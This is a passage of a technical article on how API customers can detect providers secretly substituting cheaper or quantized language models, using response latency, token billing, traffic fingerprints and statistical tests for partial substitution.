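# Detecting model substitution by API providers from latency, billing and request logs

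## What an API request reveals besides the answer

Most companies that build software on a large language model rely on a provider to run it. Their program sends text to the provider's application programming interface (API), and the provider's servers run a model on that text and return an answer. The customer picks the model by name, and the provider bills at that model's price. The weights, the billions of learned numbers that distinguish one model from another, stay on the provider's machines, where the customer cannot inspect them.

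*Model substitution* means serving a different or modified model from the one the customer requested and paid for, without telling them. Large models cost more to run than small ones, and Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* how this can tempt a provider to advertise a large model, run a small one and keep the difference. The text of an answer gives some evidence about which model produced it, and the response time, the number of tokens billed and the identifiers in the response might too.

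### From the customer to the host and back

*Create chat completion*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, shows a sample request that contains the sentence "Say hello in one sentence" and names the model gpt-6.2-astra. Software called a tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are often words or fragments of words. The model reads and writes tokens, and the provider charges by the token. Model families use different tokenizers, so the same sentence can have different token counts on different models.

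In the simplest case, the customer's program talks directly to the host, the company that runs the model. Many customers instead use a gateway, a service that sells access to many models at one address and passes each request on. "Provider" covers both. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a gateway checks the customer's credential, picks one of its own accounts with a host, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the answer and logs the token usage. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the host, so the gateway holds the whole exchange as plain text and can read or rewrite any field. The paper is mainly concerned with gateways that tamper with the commands AI agents execute, but a gateway could also change a model name or a token count. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on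 Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the customer cannot see how the gateway routes a request, which upstream model it selects, what settings it applies or how it computes the bill.

The request may wait at the host for free capacity. The model then processes the prompt and generates its answer one token at a time. If the customer asked for streaming, the host sends pieces of the answer while the model is still generating the rest, so the customer can measure two times. The time to first token is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first piece. The inter-token time is the gap between one token and the next.

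The response also carries headers, short labeled lines that precede the content. OpenAI's *API Overview* lists several, including x-request-id, a unique identifier for the request, and openai-processing-ms, the time OpenAI spent processing it. The body contains the answer, the model's name, a creation time and the usage record, which is the provider's token count for that request. The usage record in the sample shows 19 input tokens and 10 output tokens. It also gives separate counts for cached tokens and reasoning tokens. Cached tokens are input the provider had already processed for an earlier request, and it often bills them at a discount. The model generates reasoning tokens before its answer, and the customer usually pays for them without seeing them.

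| What the customer can record | Who produces it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Times of sending and of each arriving piece | The customer's own clock | Nobody can edit the readings, but a gateway or host can add delay |
| Processing time in a header | The host | The host, or any gateway on the path |
| Request identifiers | The host or gateway; the customer can add one too | Any gateway can drop or replace them on the way |
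| Returned model name, creation time, service tier | The host | The host, or any gateway on the path |
| System fingerprint, an identifier for the serving configuration | The host, on some APIs | The host, or any gateway on the path |
| Usage record | The host, or a gateway that does its own counting | Either of them |
| Charge | Whoever bills the customer | The same party |

Only the first row relies on the customer's own measurements. The returned model name is a string that someone's software fills in. OpenAI's sample response inadvertently illustrates this by pairing the name gpt-6.2-astra with a creation time in March 2025, long before that model existed. The system fingerprint was more promising because it changes with the configuration behind the API, but OpenAI now marks it as deprecated. Signed receipts or trusted hardware, where a provider offers them, could tie such fields to the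 program that ran.

The charge adds limited independent information because it is calculated from the token counts. Lin and colleagues compute the expected charge by multiplying the uncached input, cached input and output tokens by their published prices and summing the results. A bill that matches this sum confirms the provider's arithmetic, but if the counts are false, the bill will be false in the same way. Gateways also pass on numbers they did not measure. For example, the gateway OpenRouter's record of each request lists the count of cached tokens "as reported by provider".

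### What counts as substitution

In the crudest form of substitution, the provider serves a different model under the advertised name, perhaps a smaller one from the same family or one from another developer. Serving an older release under a newer name is a milder version. A provider can also keep the model but lower its numerical precision through quantization, for example by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of the original release's 16. Quantization saves memory and often speeds up the computation, but it changes the answers slightly.

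Two further kinds of substitution leave the model's weights unchanged. The provider can reduce how much the model reasons before it answers, or add instructions to the customer's prompt. Cai and colleagues tested such an instruction on Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, telling each that it was LLaMA, developed by Meta. The models then identified themselves much less reliably, which is one reason that asking a model its name gives only weak evidence of which model is running.

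Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, leave reduced reasoning out of their audit, arguing that a gateway billing by the token earns nothing extra from it. That seems right for a reseller that both pays and charges by the token. It is less convincing for a host that is short of chips at busy times or sells access at a flat rate. Shorter reasoning saves either host computing power, and the customer gets a weaker service than the one on the price list.

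Disclosed routing differs from undisclosed substitution. OpenRouter spreads requests across several hosts by default, but customers can restrict the hosts or filter them by quantization level. Customers can also list fallback models, and someone who receives a model they listed has no grounds for complaint. The same is true of a customer who requests a general model name and gets its newest version. OpenAI warns that behavior can change between versions and recommends requesting a fixed version.

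Cases that may not involve fraud are harder to classify. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that reroutes requests to a less busy variant when the requested one is overloaded. The motive may be harmless, but the customer still gets another model without being told, so this is substitution by the definition above. A bug in the serving software is different, because the provider runs the right weights but runs them badly. Even without bugs, two honest hosts can return different text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to API services for two open models under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token and should in theory repeat itself exactly. The outputs never exactly matched those of their local copies. An auditor therefore has to compare a suspect service with a range of honest ones, and *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds this into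 its test. Misconfiguration and fraud can leave the same traces because nothing in the response records intent.

### Substitution on some requests only

A provider need not substitute every time. Zhang, Zhang and Qin write the general case as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

Here P is the distribution of what the customer observes when the claimed model serves the request, R is the corresponding distribution for the substitute, and Q is the distribution the customer actually faces. The substitution rate ε is the fraction of requests that go to the substitute. It is 0 when the claimed model answers every request, 1 when the substitute does, and between the two under partial substitution, which some papers call dilution. At ε = 0.1, a substitute that answers 200 milliseconds faster than the claimed model lowers average latency by only 20 milliseconds.

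Zhang, Zhang and Qin apply the formula to returned text, but it works equally well for delays, token counts, or all three together. On a substituted request, the text, timing and token count all come from R, unless someone changes them on the way back.

The formula assumes that the provider substitutes the model independently on each request, with the same probability ε. A real provider could substitute only at peak hours, only on long prompts, or less often for customers who look like auditors. The ε that a customer measures on test requests may then differ from the ε on the requests they care about.

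### Why auditors look past the text

Most tests for substitution compare the text of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect API and to a reference endpoint, which is a service or local copy that the auditor trusts to run the claimed model. The auditor collects several answers from each, because a model seldom answers twice in the same words. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) scores each pair of answers by the number of positions at which both have the same token, then checks whether answers from one source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other. An auditor can estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups and recomputing the score. Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less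 than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released.

One check on one model costs only a dollar. Monitoring many models continuously costs more. Detecting partial substitution also takes more queries, since most of the answers come from the genuine model and provide no evidence of substitution.

Subtle changes to a model are hard to detect from its answers because they barely alter the text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of full-precision models from those of 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training answers from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Cai and colleagues also point out that a provider could match incoming prompts against known benchmark questions, then send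 those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

Newer text tests have done better than these results might suggest. The audit in *KBF* (2026) caught all 155 substitutions in its trials, and Mei and colleagues need a few hundred requests to detect a provider that substitutes on 10% of them. By-products are still worth examining because ordinary traffic already produces them. A customer who sends thousands of requests a day has thousands of delays and token counts to examine, and a provider can't evade the check by recognizing test prompts, because the customer sends none.

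### Evidence from resold APIs

The most detailed evidence of substitution in resold access comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They use "shadow API" to mean a third-party service that offers indirect access to official models, including in countries where the developers do not sell. They looked for calls to such services in the published code of papers accepted at two 2024 research conferences, then searched GitHub for the same addresses, repeating the search until they found no new services. They found 17 services, used in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

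Zhang and colleagues then audited three of the services, chosen for their popularity, public access and range of models. They requested the same eight models by OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek from each service, which makes 24 pairs of service and model. Their main tool was LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of prompts and finds the model in its database whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 pairs, the best match was a model other than the claimed one, which is the 45.83% fingerprint failure rate that later papers cite.

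The percentage is a share of service-model pairs at three services in late 2025. It is not a share of requests, because LLMmap produces one verdict per pair and does not estimate ε. The percentage also does not apply to the other 14 services or the whole market.

Seven of the 11 failures are consistent with a provider saving money by serving a lesser model. In four of them, the best match was a small open model; GPT-5 at two services, for example, looked most like GLM-4-9B. Two requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model matched its non-reasoning model, and one request for DeepSeek-Chat matched an older release. The other four failures are harder to explain this way. GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, and at two services Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model with a higher official price. One of those two services charged about seven times the official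 price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could still profit from the swap. The other charged less than the official price and would have lost money if it bought the newer model at Google's rates. Perhaps it bought access more cheaply, or perhaps LLMmap confused two closely related models.

In a trial with known models behind the endpoints, LLMmap wrongly failed 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false alarm rate, one would expect less than one false alarm among 24 pairs. However, the trial did not include genuine models with added instructions, which might make their answers resemble another entry in the database. LLMmap also always returns a model name, even when no entry matches well. The two GPT-5 endpoints that looked most like GLM-4-9B were at distances of 20.9 and 23.5 from that model's entry, while the official GPT-5 was at 13.1 from its own. This is good evidence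 that the endpoints did not behave like the official GPT-5, but much weaker evidence that they were running GLM-4-9B.

Lin and colleagues found a similar spread with a different classifier. The share of answers it attributed to GPT-5 ranged from 13% to 97% across the nine gateways in their sample that offered the model, compared with 97% on the official API.

Passing the fingerprint test does not guarantee faithful service either. All three shadow APIs passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each scored only about 37% on a set of medical licensing questions, compared with 83.82% for the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect wrong settings, truncated input or hidden changes to the prompt. Some of these would count as serving a modified model, but the 45.83% figure includes none of them.

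## How the model affects response time

A large model has more weights than a small one, so it needs more computation to produce each token. A provider that secretly replaces a large model with a small one will therefore usually answer faster, unless it deliberately delays its answers. How much faster depends on the hardware and software that run each model, which the customer rarely knows.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

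A model generates an answer in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. The model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache, so it does not have to process the whole text again at each step.

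Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, give a formula for the total time the customer waits:

total latency = TTFT + ITL₂ + ITL₃ + … + ITL_N

TTFT is the time to first token, ITL_i is the inter-token time just before token i, and N is the number of tokens in the answer. TTFT mostly reflects queueing and prefill, while the inter-token times mostly reflect decode.

The two stages have different hardware limits. In prefill, the chip loads each weight from memory once and uses it for every token in the prompt, so the speed of its arithmetic is the limit. In decode, it has to load each weight again for every token it produces. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the arithmetic units then sit idle until data arrives from memory.

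By a rough calculation, replacing a model that has 70 billion parameters (weights) with one that has 8 billion would bring the first token forward by less than a fifth of a second for a 2,000-token prompt. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes that an H100, an NVIDIA AI chip, sustains 70% of its theoretical 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that rate, reading the prompt (prefill) takes 0.2 seconds for the larger model and about 0.02 seconds for the smaller one. A busy queue could easily hide the difference, and so could a cached prompt, which lets the host skip most of prefill.

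Decode offers more to measure, since a 300-token answer contains 299 gaps between tokens.

### Estimating the time per token

If loading the weights is what limits decode, the time per token is the amount of data to load divided by the speed of loading it:

time per token ≈ (active parameters × bytes per parameter) / memory bandwidth

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, and a dense model uses all of them. NVIDIA lists the standard H100 as having 80 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 70 gigabytes. Loading it for each token takes 70 / 3,350 seconds, or about 21 milliseconds. An 8-billion-parameter model at the same precision takes about 2.4 milliseconds. For a 300-token answer, decoding would take 6.2 seconds on the larger model and 0.7 seconds on the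 smaller one.

Halving the precision halves the data, and so halves the estimate:

| Model size | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.8 ms | 2.4 ms | 1.2 ms |
| 70 billion parameters | Does not fit on one H100 | 20.9 ms | 10.4 ms |

Parameter count and precision affect generation speed only through their product, so a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes as long as a 35-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. A customer who sees tokens arriving twice as fast as before can't tell from the speed alone whether the provider has quantized the model or replaced it with one half the size.

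The estimate is also a lower bound, and real systems exceed it by very different margins. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA chips, serving one request at a time. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 81% of the speed that memory bandwidth allows on the L4, which has less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth, but only 27% on the H100. Chen traced part of this gap to a delay each time the server's main processor starts one of the many small operations needed to produce a token. This delay takes up a much larger share of the time on a fast chip than on a slow one. Recording the sequence of operations and replaying it as a unit made the H100 26% faster and the L4 3% faster, without changing the model.

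Lower precision doesn't reliably bring the expected speedup. At 16 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B took 62 milliseconds per token on the L4. Four-bit weights should cut that to about a quarter, and with one software package the time fell to 17 milliseconds. With two other common packages, it fell only to 45 and 59 milliseconds. A provider using the slowest package would serve a 4-bit model at almost the original speed.

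Chen's fastest H100 setup ran the same 16-bit model at just under 12 milliseconds per token, about five times as fast as the L4. The 21 milliseconds estimated for a model ten times larger falls between these two measurements. Customers can therefore infer little about a model's size from its inter-token time unless they know what hardware it runs on.

### Complications in commercial services

Commercial hosts serve many customers at once, often with several chips per model, and this changes the calculation further.

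A host usually handles requests in batches, so that it can load each weight once and use it for every request in the batch. Erdil models the effect for a dense model and short prompts as follows:

time per token = max( pN / B, 2Nb / C )

p is the number of bytes per parameter, N the number of parameters, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests in the batch, and C the number of arithmetic operations the chip can perform per second. The left-hand term is the loading time from the earlier estimate, and the right-hand term is the time spent on arithmetic. They are equal when b = pC / 2B, or about 300 requests for an H100 with 8-bit weights. By this estimate, extra requests add no time up to that point. At 600 requests, arithmetic takes twice as long as loading, and the 70-billion-parameter model slows from 21 to 42 milliseconds per token.

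Each request has its own key-value cache, which the chip must also read again for every new token. In Chen's figures, the cache for one conversation of 8,192 tokens with Mistral-7B takes up 1.07 gigabytes, while the model's weights take up 14.5 gigabytes. Fourteen such caches would take up about as much memory as the weights. An honest provider's decode speed can therefore depend on how many other customers it has and how long their prompts are.

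Mixture-of-experts models are even harder to identify from response time. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. For a single request, the chip loads only those few, which is why the simple estimate counts active parameters. But other requests in the batch will need other experts, which the chip must also load. If each token uses one-eighth of the experts, chosen at random, the chip must load an expected share of 1 − (7/8)^b for b requests. That is 12.5% for one request, 66% for eight and 99% for 32. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore decode as fast as a small model when the service is quiet, and much more slowly when it is busy.

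Splitting a model across several chips lets them load different parts of it at the same time, but they must then exchange results several times in every layer. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) treats this synchronization as one of the fundamental bottlenecks, alongside memory bandwidth and capacity. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 234 tokens per second, or 4.3 milliseconds per token, on 26 H100s. With more chips, the extra communication would take more time than the added chips save.

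Hosts can run large models on more chips, which narrows the speed difference between large and small models. Erdil finds that the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count when hosts optimize for speed. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well, taking at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. By the same rule, if Llama 3 8B takes 2.5 milliseconds per token, a 70-billion-parameter model should take about 7.4. The difference is about 5 milliseconds, compared with 18.5 in the single-chip estimate. Quantization also affects speed less. In the fastest multi-chip setup, the time per token varies approximately with the cube root of the bytes per parameter, so halving the precision reduces the time by about 21%.

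Speculative decoding creates a different problem for the customer. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those that come before the first rejection. The rule for accepting tokens ensures that the text has the same probability distribution as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil gives the average time per token as:

time per token = (1 − α)(t_P + γt_Q) / (1 − α^γ)

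In this formula, α is the chance that the large model accepts a drafted token, γ is the number of tokens drafted at a time, and t_P and t_Q are the times for one pass of the large and small models. If the 70-billion-parameter model from the table uses the 8-billion one as its draft model, with five tokens per draft and an acceptance rate of 80%, the average time per token falls from 20.9 to 9.8 milliseconds. The table gives 10.4 milliseconds for the same model at 4 bits without speculative decoding. So speculative decoding, which doesn't affect the quality of the answers, can produce nearly the same speedup as quantization, which might lower it.

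Speculative decoding also makes speed depend on what the model is writing, because the draft model is more often right about predictable text. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) compared easy requests, such as counting to 100, with harder ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 was equally fast on both, but the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on the easy requests as on the harder ones. Carlini and Nasr could not tell which technique OpenAI was using. Still, a customer of that service whose requests became easier could have seen faster responses without any change of model.

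### From the host to the customer

Encryption hides what a packet of data contains but not when it arrives, so timing differences are still visible in encrypted traffic. A constant network delay doesn't remove them either. If every packet takes 100 milliseconds to reach the customer, the whole answer arrives 100 milliseconds late, but the gaps between packets stay the same. The gaps change only when the delay varies from one packet to the next.

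Carlini and Nasr confirmed in 2024 that an outsider could measure the timing of production models from OpenAI and Anthropic over encrypted connections. The servers for Claude 3 Opus sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so the gap between packets did not always match the gap between tokens. Carlini and Nasr corrected for this by estimating the number of tokens from the packet's size. This is easier for an API customer, who receives the decrypted text and can count the tokens in each piece.

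A service's timing can also change without notice. A classifier that Carlini and Nasr trained on GPT-3.5's timing worked for about a month, then suddenly did no better than guessing. They suspect OpenAI changed how it served the model.

### Identifying 26 models from their traffic

*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether timing could identify the model behind a service. The concern was substitution, particularly by a reseller that claims to offer its own advanced model but passes requests to someone else's.

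The first tests used 16 small open models from Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, all running on the same consumer graphics card. With the client program on the same machine, the average time between tokens ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 1B to 9.9 milliseconds for Gemma 2 9B. The standard deviation was about 1 millisecond at most, so the models were fairly easy to tell apart. Larger models were generally slower, as the bandwidth estimate predicts. However, Granite3-moe, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 7.2 milliseconds, about the same as the dense Llama 3 8B and far slower than the dense Llama 3.2 3B, which averaged 4.4 milliseconds.

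Hardware affected response time much more than the choice of model did. When Alhazbi and colleagues ran the models on a CPU instead of a GPU, the inter-token times rose about tenfold, to between 20 and 140 milliseconds.

Alhazbi and colleagues then moved the client further away. Over a local network, the average gap between packets was less than 1 millisecond longer than the original inter-token time, but the standard deviation grew to between 5 and 9 milliseconds. In the remote test, an encrypted tunnel connected a server in Qatar to a client in Sweden. The average gap ranged from 57 to 176 milliseconds, and the standard deviation from 100 to 306 milliseconds. They attribute these results to network conditions and conclude that simple timing statistics are probably impractical over the internet.

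For every model, the average gap between packets was 13 to 21 times as long remotely as locally, and the remote averages still put the models in roughly the same order. Variation in network delay can scatter packets, but it can't make the average gap 20 times longer unless the whole answer also takes 20 times longer to arrive. More likely, the tunnel bundled many tokens into each packet. If so, a single gap was nearly useless for identifying the model, but the average speed of a long stream still carried information about it.

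Alhazbi and colleagues next trained a neural network to recognize the 16 models from remote traffic. The network memorized its training data and did poorly on new examples when it was given only raw packet sizes and arrival times. So they divided the traffic into half-second windows, starting a new one every tenth of a second, and computed 36 features for each window. The features include the packet rate, the average and spread of the gaps between packets, the regularity of the timing, and the correlation between packet size and timing.

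The final classifier takes as input 128 consecutive windows, or about 13 seconds of continuous traffic. Its main part is a recurrent network that processes the windows in sequence, both forward and backward, and carries information from one to the next. An attention mechanism learns how much weight to give to different parts of the sequence.

In the second half of the experiment, they trained the same kind of classifier on ten proprietary models: three from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and four from Mistral. They recorded about 3,000 seconds of training traffic per model from the companies' chat websites rather than their APIs. Each test used about 1,000 seconds of new traffic.

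| Models | Difference between training and test traffic | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 small models, remote server | New recordings from the remote setup | Above 0.85 for most; about 0.6–0.7 for the Phi models |
| 10 proprietary models | Another day | 0.85 |
| 10 proprietary models | Client in Sweden instead of Qatar | 0.74 |
| 10 proprietary models | Connection through a VPN server in Germany | 0.71 |

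The F1 score combines how often the classifier is right when it names a model with the share of that model's samples it finds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among ten equally common models would score about 0.1, so even the VPN result is far better than chance. A VPN sends traffic through an extra server and encrypts it again, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for some of the effects of a gateway.

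Most of the classifier's errors were between models from the same company. It confused GPT-4o with GPT-4, and Microsoft's Phi-3 with Phi-3.5. With the VPN on, it also confused GPT-4o mini with GPT-4. This last error would worry an auditor, because the cheaper mini model is a likely substitute for the larger GPT-4.

### What the traffic fingerprint identifies

These results are good evidence that a known service leaves a recognizable pattern in its traffic, and that the pattern can persist across days and client locations. How much of the pattern comes from the model is less clear. Each company's website has its own servers and format for streaming text, and the 36 features include packet sizes as well as timing, so the classifier might partly be recognizing Anthropic's website rather than Claude. It tends to confuse models from the same company, which fits this explanation, although those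 models may also have similar designs.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) later compared timing with other features of encrypted traffic in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They ran ten open models on their own server and trained a classifier on 168 traffic features. The classifier identified the model 95.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.5% with only the timing features and 94.2% with only the features of bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. Removing the timing features from the full set did not change the average accuracy. The burst features include durations and pauses, so they contain some timing information, but in a separate analysis the number of bytes per burst was the most informative feature group.

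Packet sizes give someone spying on encrypted traffic clues about the hidden text, but a customer already has the text. Two of the ten models were versions of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one with extra training in scientific reasoning, and the classifier recognized them 100% and 96.7% of the time. The bandwidth estimate gives both versions the same decode speed. Pouryousef and colleagues attribute the difference to how the extra training changed the model's responses, which a customer can read directly. The 66.5% for timing alone is therefore a better guide to what traffic could tell a customer beyond the text, though it comes from a single server under controlled conditions.

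Packet sizes can also reflect details unrelated to how a model works. The smallest burst in a response was almost constant for each model, and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that streaming, termination or metadata records may be responsible. The messages may have included the model's name, so that a longer name made a longer message. In that case, a dishonest provider would send the name of the model it claims to serve, and the burst size would match that model instead of the one actually running.

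The pattern also depends on how people use the model. When Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after the prompts, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, lowered accuracy to between 75% and 88.8%. An auditor would need to keep both the same when comparing a suspect service with a reference endpoint.

Neither experiment trained a classifier on one kind of hardware and tested it on another. Alhazbi and colleagues argue that production hardware rarely changes, and that an auditor can recalibrate when it does. But recalibrating requires traffic from a service known to be running the claimed model on the new hardware. A customer who notices a sudden change in speed usually has no access to such a service, and does not know whether the hardware or the model changed.

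They also assume that a dishonest reseller would not disguise its timing, because delays would make the service worse and arouse suspicion. This makes sense for random delays, but it is less persuasive when the substitute is faster than the claimed model. A provider could slow an 8-billion-parameter model from 2.4 to 21 milliseconds per token to match the speed the customer expects from the larger one.

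These experiments differ from a real audit mainly because they use a closed list of models. The classifiers are trained on traffic from 10, 16 or 20 models and, like the text-based LLMmap, always return one of those names. If a provider served a new model, or a familiar one on unfamiliar hardware, the classifier could return the claimed model's name, which would appear to confirm that the service was honest. An auditor needs a method that can also report that no listed model matches, with a known false-alarm rate across the hardware and software that honest hosts use, but neither experiment measures this.

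A customer with a long record of one endpoint's inter-token times can look for a substitution by checking whether the times have changed, without identifying the model. This requires no list of candidate models and no knowledge of the hardware, but it can't detect a substitution made before the record began.

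## How many requests a rare latency shift needs

If a substitute answers every request and is typically one standard deviation faster than the claimed model, a customer with a good record of past response times needs about nine requests to notice. If the provider substitutes on one request in a hundred, the other 99 are unaffected, and the number of requests the customer needs depends on the substitution rate, the size of the shift and the choice of test.

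The calculation is simplest when the customer knows the baseline latency exactly, the baseline doesn't change, and delays are independent across requests. Real traffic often violates these assumptions, for example when a busy hour slows many requests at once, so the results are closer to a best case than a forecast.

Let x be the number of standard deviations by which a response is faster than the honest average. Honest responses have an average x of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Substituted responses have an average x of δ, and we first assume they have the same standard deviation. If the substitute is slower, the customer reverses the sign of x.

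### Testing the average

The simplest test compares the average of n responses with the baseline. For an honest service, this average varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n. If the service substitutes on a fraction ε of requests, the average varies around εδ instead.

To limit false alarms to 5%, the customer flags the service when the average exceeds 1.645/√n, because a normal variable exceeds 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time. For 90% power, εδ has to lie another 1.282 standard deviations above that line. Setting εδ equal to (1.645 + 1.282)/√n and solving for n gives:

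n ≈ ((z for false alarms + z for power) / (εδ))² = 8.56 / (εδ)²

Suppose honest response times have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, and a substitute that is 200 milliseconds faster answers 10% of requests. Then ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, and the customer needs about 860 requests. The average of 860 honest times has a standard deviation of about 6.8 milliseconds, and the customer flags any drop in the average of more than 11.2 milliseconds. The substitution lowers the average by 20 milliseconds, so the customer flags it nine times out of ten.

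| Substitution rate ε | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,400 | 860 | 210 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 340,000 | 86,000 | 21,000 | 9,500 |
| 0.001 | 34 million | 8.6 million | 2.1 million | 950,000 |

The formula divides by the square of the substitution rate ε, so a rate ten times lower requires a hundred times as many requests. A customer who sends 5,000 requests a day would collect 860 in a few hours, 86,000 in 17 days and 8.6 million in almost five years.

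These figures are somewhat too low because mixing in substituted responses also widens the spread of latencies. Correcting for this raises 860 to about 890. The correction is larger when shifts are large and fairly common, raising the 95 in the top right corner to 126.

A customer who knows δ can use somewhat fewer requests by averaging the likelihood ratio instead of x, which gives more weight to the fastest responses. For these normal distributions, the ratio is e^(δx − δ²/2). Zhang, Zhang and Qin give a general formula for the requests needed when the substitute closely resembles the claimed model. It has the same form as the one above, but replaces δ² with a measure of how much the likelihood ratio varies under honest service. With δ = 1, that measure is e − 1 ≈ 1.72, so the 86,000 requests fall to about 50,000. They also prove that no test can avoid the dependence on 1/ε² if the two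 models are similar enough.

### Counting very fast responses

Testing the average works poorly when shifts are rare but large. With ε = 0.01, δ = 3 and 1,500 requests, about 15 responses come from the substitute, and together they add about 45 standard deviations to the total. Ordinary variation alone typically moves the total by about 39 standard deviations, so the test would catch the substitution only about a third of the time.

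Now suppose the customer counts only responses at least three standard deviations faster than the baseline. A normal variable falls that far below its mean with probability 0.00135, so 1,500 honest requests produce about two such responses. Half of the 15 substituted responses also meet this threshold, raising the expected count to 9.5. If the customer flags a count of six or more, the false-alarm rate is 1.7% and the power is 91%.

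The smallest sample that reaches 90% power is about 1,260 requests, with the test flagging at a count of five. As the sample grows, this threshold rises in whole numbers, and power drops at each rise. Zhang, Zhang and Qin therefore require power to stay at or above 90% for every larger sample too. The customer then needs about 1,460 requests, compared with 9,500 for the test on average latency.

Counting loses its advantage when the shift is small:

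| Shift δ, with ε = 0.01 | Test on the average | Count beyond three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86,000 | 270,000 |
| 2 | 21,000 | 7,300 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 1,260 |
| 4 | 5,400 | 550 |

With δ = 1, only 2.3% of substituted responses exceed the line, so the customer discards almost all the evidence. Lowering the line to two standard deviations cuts the number of requests required to about 106,000, which is still more than a test on average latency requires.

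*Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) shows that for weak shifts the best place for the line is at 2δ, twice as far from the baseline as the typical substituted response. As the line t moves out, the number of substituted responses beyond it falls roughly as e^(−(t − δ)²/2), while the random variation in the number of honest responses beyond it falls roughly as e^(−t²/4). The number of substituted responses is largest relative to that variation at t = 2δ. For stronger shifts, 2δ can lie beyond almost every response in the sample, and the line should then be near the point beyond which there are almost no honest responses.

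All these counts depend on how often an honest provider's responses pass the line, and response times rarely follow a normal distribution. If 1% of those responses passed it instead of 0.135%, 1,500 requests would produce about 15 fast responses, and a customer who flags at six would almost certainly accuse an honest provider. Using the correct 1%, the customer would need about 4,200 requests. Setting the line from recorded responses, for example at the fastest 0.1% of those from an honest provider, is safer than assuming a normal distribution.

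Mei and colleagues apply this kind of count to text. They score each answer by how surprising it is under the claimed model, adjust for shifts that affect the whole batch, and count the answers that still score above 3. To set how many such answers trigger a flag, they simulate honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, take the 95th percentile of the count for each, and use the largest.

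The test detected substitution less often when the two models were more similar. With 200 answers of at most 30 tokens, it detected a smaller Gemma model standing in for Gemma-4-31B in 29% of trials at ε = 0.05, 89% at 0.1 and 100% at 0.25. For an older Qwen release standing in for a newer one of the same size, the rates were 9%, 33% and 73%. Doubling the sample to 400 answers raised the Qwen detection rate at ε = 0.1 from 33% to 62%.

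The count also gives an estimate of the substitution rate, ε. Zhang, Zhang and Qin estimate it as (f − a)/(q − a), where f is the observed fraction of responses beyond the line, a is the fraction expected from honest service, and q is the fraction expected from the substitute. Ten fast responses in 1,500, with q = 0.5, give an estimate of 1.1%. A customer who does not know the substitute can set q to 1, its largest possible value, and get a lower estimate of 0.5%. Neither estimate accounts for chance variation, which is large when the count is only ten.

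### When one response is enough

Sometimes honest service almost never produces a certain kind of response, so that seeing it once is strong evidence. Let q be the chance that a substituted response shows this sign. Each request shows it with probability εq, and the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − εq)^n, which is at most e^(−εqn). Zhang, Zhang and Qin set this equal to the miss probability the customer will accept:

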